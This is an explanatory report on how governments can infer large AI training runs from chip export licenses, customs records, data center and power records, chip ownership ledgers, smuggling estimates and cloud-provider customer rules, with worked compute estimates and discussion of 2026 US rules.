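# What chips, data centers and power grids reveal about frontier AI training

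## What a training run needs and which records it leaves

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, produce them by running very large computations in data centers. Governments have reasons to track these computations but rarely see them directly. However, their agencies collect records for trade control, planning, air quality or the electricity supply, such as export licenses, customs declarations, building permits and grid connection requests. Officials can combine these records to estimate whether a large computation is under way. The estimate depends on what the computation physically needs and where it leaves traces.

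### Training, inference and reinforcement learning

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). Training sets the weights. During training, a language model predicts the next word of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over an enormous body of text. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model, and it lasts from days to months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and it does not change the weights.

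After this first phase, called pretraining, developers usually keep training the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This counts as training because it changes the model, but the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which is the same kind of work as inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) says that these later stages typically need much less computation than pretraining. That may no longer be a safe assumption, because Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, expects developers to keep increasing the computation they put into reinforcement learning.

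### Chips, buildings and power

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP, and the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second. Developers use specialized chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, which carry out many operations at once. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a German trade press article on an industry speed test, gives two reasons why developers need thousands of these chips. Large models often do not fit into the memory of a single chip or server, and a computation that would take months on a few machines can finish in days or weeks on many. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so operators usually put them close together on a fast network.

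Hardwareluxx counts 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and 440,000 GB300 chips in Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an older chip. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 1.11 million H100-equivalents at the start of November 2026, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

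This many chips need a large power supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models, multiplies this by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and by a further 1.08 for cooling and other overhead at an efficient modern site. For 100,000 H100s, this gives about 127 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment, and about 138 MW for the whole facility. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so a site that used them would draw less power for the same computing capacity. Almost all of the electricity becomes heat, which the cooling system has to remove.

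In a white paper written with the power research institute EPRI, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs drew more than 100 MW and that their power demand had grown 2.2-fold per year. It forecast that the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. Epoch AI also estimates that the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has a capital cost of $35 billion.

### Why governments look at computing power

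Sastry and colleagues credit a 2018 work by Tim Hwang as one of the first to point out how much computing power matters for governing AI. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave the first detailed plan for monitoring computing power. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model. Shavit's premise was that governments may need to enforce rules on advanced AI within their borders and check each other's compliance. Inspectors would follow chips from the factory to their owners. The chips would also save occasional snapshots of the model in their memory, and the developer would later have to show which training run had produced them.

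A year later Sastry and colleagues set out why hardware is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost. Chips are physical goods that an inspector can count, their speed is listed in published specifications, and few companies can make them. A data center large enough for frontier training is also hard to overlook, although an operator could put one underground or inside another industrial facility.

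A government could ask developers what they are training. Sastry and colleagues write that before October 2023, the US government typically learned of a new frontier model when the public did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 then required companies to notify the government of their largest training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even when developers must report, the government relies on their word. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

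The difficulty is greater between rival states because one side may be hiding something. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) assume this in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* and look for evidence that a government could gather without the other side's consent, including customs data, energy consumption and financial transactions. Poor evidence can also be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues recall the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile capabilities created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles.

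### The path of a chip

A chip passes through six steps between the factory and a training run, and each step creates records.

| Step | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Made | Production and test records | Manufacturer and chip designer |
| Sold | Orders, invoices, payments | Seller, buyer and their banks |
| Shipped | Customs declaration; export license where the law requires one | Customs service; export control agency (in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security) |
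| Installed | Building and air permits, water supply records; equipment inventory | Local and state agencies, water utility; data center operator |
| Powered | Interconnection request, meter readings | Grid operator and electric utility |
| Given a job | Job logs, chip-hours, customer account | Data center operator or cloud provider |

Manufacturing is the most concentrated stage of the chip supply chain. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so very few companies know how many exist. Their production records are commercial secrets, and a government sees little of them unless it has the legal power to demand them.

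When chips are sold and shipped, they are still identifiable goods in known quantities. Wasil and colleagues suggest treating a sudden surge in a region's AI chip imports, far beyond what its declared data centers need, as a warning sign. But sales and shipping records have gaps, because a chip that stays in the United States needs no export license and a buyer can resell it. Sastry and colleagues discuss closing such gaps with an international chip registry, to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. They leave unresolved how to give each chip a physical identifier at reasonable cost without damaging it.

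Once the chips reach a building, the public records describe the building and its power supply, and they don't have to mention the chips. A building permit describes floor space and cooling equipment, an air permit describes generators, and an interconnection request (an application to connect a new power plant or large electricity user to the grid) gives a number of megawatts. An official must estimate from these how many chips the building or power supply could support, which introduces error. The utility's meter also does not record behind-the-meter power, which the operator generates on site.

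The last step produces the most informative records, and they are private. When a user starts a job, software assigns chips to it and keeps a log. Cloud providers bill customers by the chip-hour, so they need an accurate count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what providers already collect for commercial purposes: chip type and configuration, chip-hours, the layout of the network between the chips, power draw and network bandwidth use. These data would help a great deal in identifying a training run.

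The earlier records, such as permits, may also name only the owner of the data center, not the company whose model is on the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. SpaceX built its data centers for its own models but now rents some capacity to Anthropic and Google.

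### From chips to FLOP

There are two ways to estimate how much computation went into a model, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes. One is to count the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. For the usual kind of language model this comes to about 6 × the number of weights × the number of words or word fragments it processed in training. Epoch AI prefers this method when the details are available, but an outsider often does not have them. The other method starts from the hardware:

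**Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time**

Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so the calculation has to include the share of peak performance they achieve. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical share for large training runs.

Suppose a training run uses 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed for 90 days. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, so together they run at 40% of 10^20, or 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, that comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

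The result falls to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% of peak speed and rises to 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%, a modest range for this kind of estimate. Peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 can reach roughly 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for part of the work. Duration can change the result more. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by about 1.4 times per year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a developer who started later would have better chips and algorithms. Ninety days is therefore a moderate assumption, and nine months on the same chips would give about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

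A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be among the largest on record. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, and the largest known run in its summary of key findings is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Larger runs may well have happened without a published figure. Even the estimates for well-known models can be imprecise. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 and labels the estimate "speculative", which in its database means it could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction.

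### Capacity evidence and activity evidence

An official can estimate the number of chips from shipments, permits or grid records, look up their peak speed, and fairly safely assume what share of that peak they reach. Training time is harder to estimate. Licenses and building permits don't show when the chips started work on a particular model, how many of them took part, or whether they trained anything at all. Without this information, 3 × 10^26 FLOP is only an estimate of what the site could do in 90 days.

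Capacity evidence is evidence that a site or company could carry out a training run, while activity evidence is evidence that one is taking place. The owner of the 100,000 chips could use them for one large training run, run hundreds of small experiments, answer questions from chatbot users, or rent them to climate scientists, and the shipping records, permits and grid connection would be the same in every case. Electricity readings come closest to activity evidence because they show at least that the chips are busy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests in simulation whether a fast meter can pick up the rhythm of training.

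The other uses are common enough that capacity alone is weak evidence of a frontier run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had around 20–30% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that training accounts for only about a third of AI power demand, while experiments and inference account for the rest. A large site does not imply a large run either. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center at the time could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month.

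Executive Order 14110 set separate reporting thresholds for the two kinds of evidence, capacity and activity. Companies had to report any computing cluster in a single data center with a fast internal network and a peak above 10^20 operations per second, and any training run that used more than 10^26 operations. The cluster in the example is exactly at the first threshold. At 40% of peak, it would pass the second after 29 days if its owner used all of it to train one model.

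Capacity evidence is more useful for ruling a run out. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 900 days to reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP at the same share of peak, more than three times the longest duration that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. An official who trusts the chip count can rule out that site as the sole location of such a run. The official can't rule out the company that owns the site, because developers can spread one run over several places, as Google DeepMind has already done by training models across multiple campuses.

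## Counting chips from export licenses and shipment records

An export license is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the licenses for AI chips. An applicant describes the chips and their performance, the quantity, the recipient and the intended use, so a license file is one of the most direct records of AI hardware that a government holds.

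Whether a seller needs an export license depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. The Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the controls a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Sales that don't need a license don't appear in license files. Nvidia designed a less powerful chip, the H20, to comply with the controls, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the department began requiring licenses for them in April 2025.

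After the Bureau of Industry and Security approves an application, the exporter files the shipment in the Automated Export System, the electronic declaration for goods leaving the country, and keeps records for five years. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives estimated times of about 30 minutes for the general license application and three minutes for the shipment filing.

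### The January 2026 rule on the H200

The same document sets much more demanding requirements for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Until January 2026 the bureau normally refused licenses to send it to China. The bureau now decides case by case whether to allow the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to be exported from the United States to China and Macau. To qualify for this case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

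TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because halving the bit length doubles the speed. An official can convert a license into H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of chips by their TPP and dividing by 16,000. A license for 50,000 chips just under the limit would come to about 66,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, these could carry out roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

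An applicant who wants the case-by-case review has to provide information that is useful well beyond trade control:

| The applicant provides | What an official can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Number of units shipped to US customers for use in the United States | Domestic sales of that chip model |
| TPP, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth of connections to other chips | Computing capacity, and how well the chips would work together |
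| Peak power consumption | How much electricity a site with these chips would need |
| The recipient's physical security and customer checks | Who controls access to the chips |
| Remote users in China, Russia and six other places, or with parent companies there | Who might run computations on the chips |

Applicants must report their US shipments of a chip because the rule caps exports to China and Macau at half that number. A company that had shipped one million units for use in the United States could send at most 500,000 there. The rule's introduction applies this cap to the number of chips shipped, while the binding text applies it to their combined TPP. For a single chip model the result is the same, since every unit has the same TPP. The bureau may check the US figure by any method it considers appropriate.

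An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test every shipment before export to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale, and it can test a representative sample from each batch. Because the testing takes place in the United States, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on the way to China, which creates US border records that a direct shipment would not. The test doesn't verify how many chips the recipient will receive or how the chips will be used there.

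The part of the application closest to training is a condition on recipients that rent out computing power. They may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users the license doesn't name, unless the bureau agrees. The rule doesn't require anyone to declare a planned training run, its size or its start date.

A license also doesn't establish that any chips were shipped. Nvidia had received licenses for the H200 by early 2026, but shipments had not begun when Nvidia's quarter ended in January, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip ownership. Later that year, Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Adding up the licensed quantities would have overestimated the number of chips in China.

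### Chips that stay in the United States

Chips for a US data center need no export license, so SpaceXAI could install the roughly 550,000 Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 without creating any license records. This is the main gap in export records as a source on frontier training, because US companies own most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that the five largest US cloud and technology companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity.

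The H200 rule narrows this gap only a little. Under the rule, the bureau gets a domestic total for a chip that the seller wants to export to China, but not the names of the US buyers. The rule also leaves out Blackwell, the newer generation of Nvidia chips used in Colossus 2, because they are too powerful to qualify.

Customs records cover more than export licenses do, since most AI chips come from factories in Asia and cross a border on the way to a US data center. A customs entry can be quite precise. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation, cites Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips worth about $787 million in November 2025.

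Other entries may give only the value of a server shipment, so an analyst has to estimate the number of chips by dividing by a price per chip. The November imports work out at about $45,000 per chip. Bloomberg put Megaspeed's total imports since 2023 at $4.6 billion or more. At the November price, that would be about 103,000 chips, about a quarter fewer than the 136,000 or more that Bloomberg counted, presumably because the company had also bought cheaper models.

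The importer may also not be the eventual user. Nvidia often sells chips to server manufacturers, which build them into servers and deliver the servers to the company that will run them. A customs entry in the manufacturer's name would show that chips arrived in the country but not who the final owner is.

Two countries can record the same trade differently. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is a good reason to investigate, but it can't be converted into a number of AI chips, because the category may include ordinary servers and the two customs services may classify goods differently.

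### How long before the chips are in use

License applications come before shipments, and shipments come before any computation. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in early 2025 that about three months passed between buying chips and earning money from them. Epoch AI assumes this delay had shrunk to about five weeks by the end of 2025, because idle chips are expensive and CoreWeave had become faster at installing them. Other buyers can wait longer if a server manufacturer has to assemble the machines first or the building has no power yet.

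A shipment record is useful as an early warning. An official can use it to estimate the earliest date a training run on those chips could start and to identify a company that may hold them. The run could start within weeks of delivery, or it might never happen.

### Building a ledger of chips

To estimate how much computing capacity might be missing from these records, an official needs a total to compare them with. The best total would come from the factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, points out that only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A government with access to the production records of these companies and of TSMC could count chips before anyone sold them.

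Outsiders without that access estimate chip counts from revenue. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's reported revenue, estimates how much came from each type of chip, and divides each amount by that chip's average price. It then allocates the chips among owners using Nvidia's regular statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, along with financial analysts' estimates of each customer's share. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated shares of 21% for Microsoft, about 13% for Meta, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle.

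Large customers pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. If these customers make up a share *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, the correction is:

**Chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)**

If a customer buys half the chips sold and gets a 10% discount, the average price divided by that customer's price is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. The discount therefore adds up to 6% to a large customer's chip count, which is small compared with the uncertainty about its share.

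Epoch AI had better evidence for CoreWeave, which published both its number of chips and its power capacity. During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI adjusted this figure for newer chips and used it to convert CoreWeave's 2025 power additions into chips, estimating that the company had about 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of that year. To check the estimate, Epoch AI calculated that renting out this many chips should bring in $4.93 billion, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The check relies on assumed rental prices and assumes that customers used 80% of the capacity, but it suggests that the chip count is roughly right.

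Few owners publish this much. Epoch AI also has less data on chips that companies design for themselves. In March 2026, it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after accounting for figures from Amazon, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data.

### How much the ledger leaves unexplained

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ledger to estimate how much hardware could be hidden. They count 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, as traced to a known owner. They attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. They call these units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips would differ.

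Epoch AI's ownership estimates run to the end of 2025, and the world's stock of chips has grown since then. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's data center revenue was 75% higher than a year earlier.

If the traced owners hold the chips the ledger assigns to them, the subtraction shows that at most 4.5 million H100-equivalents are in unknown hands, or 3.36 million excluding the Chinese total. This bound is far too high to rule out a hidden training run, because 3.36 million H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 10^28 FLOP in 90 days, around 20 times as much as the largest known run.

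Most of this capacity is probably not hidden. Epoch AI believes dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the unassigned Nvidia chips. Nvidia got 15% of its data center revenue in 2025 from what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which national governments promote and companies usually own. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

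Small errors elsewhere in the count can also change the remainder a lot. A 5% error in the total is about one million H100-equivalents, or 30% of the 3.36 million. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data, the "Other" category was too large by about that amount until April 2026 because Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips.

Some purchased chips are not running yet. The Epoch AI essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were running, assuming a one-quarter delay between purchase and operation. The total excludes Nvidia's own stock of unsold and undelivered hardware, worth $21 billion at the time.

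The bound's greatest weakness is that it applies to who owns chips and gives little information about where they are or who uses them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of the world's chips, or about three million. A company could do an undeclared training run on chips that the ledger correctly lists as its own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page lists rented chips under the cloud company, so a run by Anthropic on Amazon's hardware would appear under Amazon.

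Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail if dangerous models need less computation. Smaller clusters are easier to hide in ordinary buildings, and several million unaccounted-for chips could supply many of them.

### Chips diverted to China

Part of the unexplained capacity is in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's total.

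Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left legitimate channels. Epoch AI reduces this number for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and increases it for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market in 2024, about 40 to 150, by their annual sales, about 200 to 12,000 chips each. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

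| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the 2024 estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. The largest unknown is how much smuggling investigators discover. Epoch AI assumed a median of about a quarter, with a range of 10% to 80%, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The alleged 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 if investigators discover 80%, and 2.8 million if they discover 10%, before any reduction for false allegations.

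Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1.12 million H100-equivalents for China may leave out smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's ownership page does. If so, adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would raise China's holdings to about 1.8 million and lower the other remainder to about 2.7 million. This is a national total, and much of it may be in small lots. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, far too few for a frontier training run. The estimates also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice that a US rule of November 2026 began to restrict.

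Trade records alone would have revealed very little of this diversion. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in trade data for 2023 to 2025. It counted only chips named explicitly in the documents and believes the true volume is higher. A single US indictment alleges that $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware was diverted, nearly 200 times as much.

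### Megaspeed

US officials became suspicious of Megaspeed partly because its chip imports didn't match the capacity of the data centers it had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Officials could make the same simple comparison for any large importer.

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement cited in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell' list*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on that list in June, and US and Singaporean officials later inspected the company in person.

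Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. Bloomberg reported that the figure Nvidia gave US officials for chips sold to Megaspeed through Nvidia's partners was also 50,000 too low. The 17,544 chips in the Malaysian records arrived five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components.

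Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's inspection are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Working together, they could carry out a training run of more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The missing chips were not necessarily smuggled. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses containing the missing hardware, without giving a number, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of it was diverted. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed says that it complies with all laws, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

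Even the manufacturer may not know how many of its chips a customer has, so an official should compare the manufacturer's sales figures with customs data from the importing country and, where possible, with a physical count.

### Checking the location of chips after sale

A location check would let officials test the paper records without visiting every site. One method measures how long a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. A slow network can make a chip appear farther away than it is, so a late answer doesn't prove the chip has moved, and officials would need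 to test it again. The check fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine.

A simpler alternative is software that reports a data center's inventory to the manufacturer. In early December 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are for US government audits. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

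Either method could have shown within days whether Megaspeed's missing chips had left the countries where they were supposed to be. The result would still be only evidence of computing capacity. A requirement for exported chips would also provide no information about the chips in US data centers.

The Chip Security Act would make such checks mandatory, but early reports differ on what it requires. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that this version did not require companies to build in location tracking. A committee press release relayed in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* described location verification as one of its main provisions.

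By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to keep it in the final bill, which Congress had not yet passed, Eastland reports. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The March version gave the department a year to write the reporting rules. If the final text keeps that deadline, officials may not receive regular reports before the end of 2027.

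## What cloud providers must learn about their customers

Shipment records and location checks can establish where chips are, but the company using them may be on another continent, renting them over a network from a cloud provider. The provider knows who its customers are. Its account records are most useful for identifying developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their chips.

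### What a provider can see without reading the data

A cloud provider creates a record each time it opens an account, takes payment or assigns machines. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a statement by the US digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, lists the details that a 2024 US proposal would have required providers to collect from foreign customers. They include the customer's name, address, email address and telephone number, the credit card or cryptocurrency wallet that paid the bill, and the IP address and time of each login. The IP addresses suggest where a customer's staff work, although a customer can route its connection through another country.

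Providers also count chips and hours for billing, and they know how they connected the machines. Each of these records can point to a large training run, but other uses can produce the same pattern.

| Record | What would suggest a large training run | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | An AI developer, or an unknown company renting far more chips than its business seems to need | A developer renting chips for inference; a reseller |
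| Number and type of chips | Tens of thousands of recent AI chips for one customer | A popular chatbot |
| Hours | The chips start together and run day and night for weeks | A long reservation, which may cost the same if the chips are idle |
| Connections | One fast network across all the chips | Climate or physics simulations; inference on a cluster built for training |

The network is probably the most informative of these. In pretraining, all the chips work on one model and exchange results constantly. For inference, a company usually runs many separate copies of its model, each on one or a few servers, and the copies exchange little. A customer that insists on a fast network across 30,000 chips probably plans to use them together. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize because much of it resembles inference.

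The chip-hours a customer buys set an upper limit on the size of its training run. An H100 at 40% of peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, or 32,000 chips for 90 days. If the developer reached 50% of peak and used the faster 8-bit numbers throughout, 28 million would be enough. A customer that bought fewer than 28 million H100-hours over nine months, which Epoch AI considers the longest worthwhile duration for a run, can't have completed such a run with that provider alone. A customer that bought 100 million may have trained a frontier model or only answered chatbot requests.

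Some customers rent whole machines and install their own scheduling software. The provider then has no log of individual jobs and knows only how long it rented out the machines. It could look for signs of training in the chips' power draw, but it would have to collect and analyze those readings for that purpose.

### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for US cloud providers, similar to banks' identity checks. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, in January 2021. It directed the department to make providers verify the identity of foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president power over transactions with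 foreigners during a declared emergency.

In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to add a reporting requirement for AI training. US cloud providers would have to report whenever a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks. Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement would cover models that exceeded both of the order's thresholds, one for the total computation used in the training run and one for the computing capacity of the cluster.

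The proposal would have required providers to work out which of their users were foreign, so Americans would have had to prove their status too. A provider that learned that a transaction could result in the training of such a model would have had to give the department information about the customer. CDT considered the definition vague enough to cover many models.

These reports would have come much closer to evidence of activity than an export license does, because they would have linked a named customer to a training run, while a license identifies only a recipient of chips. They would still have depended on what the provider knew, so a customer that rented whole machines and did not disclose its plans might not have triggered a report.

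The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports, which never became mandatory. It left the 2021 order in place, so the department could still have completed the part of the rule on customer identity.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The 2024 proposal concerned US providers. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but they could rent them from data centers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 that export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology.

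The bureau had begun to qualify this position by May 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) describes guidance warning that a seller might need a license to supply a foreign cloud provider that trained AI models for Chinese companies. This applied if the seller knew, or thought it highly probable, that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

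The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau clearer authority by extending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that the government could restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services. The bureau had called for its passage and it had some support from both parties, but it had not become law by November 18, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

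### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule without the bill. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which means it applies while the public comments on it. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The release's title uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, following an executive order.

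A seller now needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data center if the seller knows that the data center provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from restricted countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP. The restricted countries are Macau and more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them, so the rule applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

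The seller's "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and it extends to the customer's customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), computing power counts if a customer from an unrestricted country uses it to train models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or merely provides models to that company.

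An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips among its own buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across linked data centers. Data centers are linked if physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The rule leaves open whether an operator must also add up the capacity rented by separate customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s, each would have about 6.3 million TPP, but their combined 12.7 million would exceed the threshold.

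The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data center starts providing this much capacity to restricted companies after delivery, the change counts as a new transfer and needs a license, even if the chips have not moved. Data centers that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose, and that applying by the deadline is not enough.

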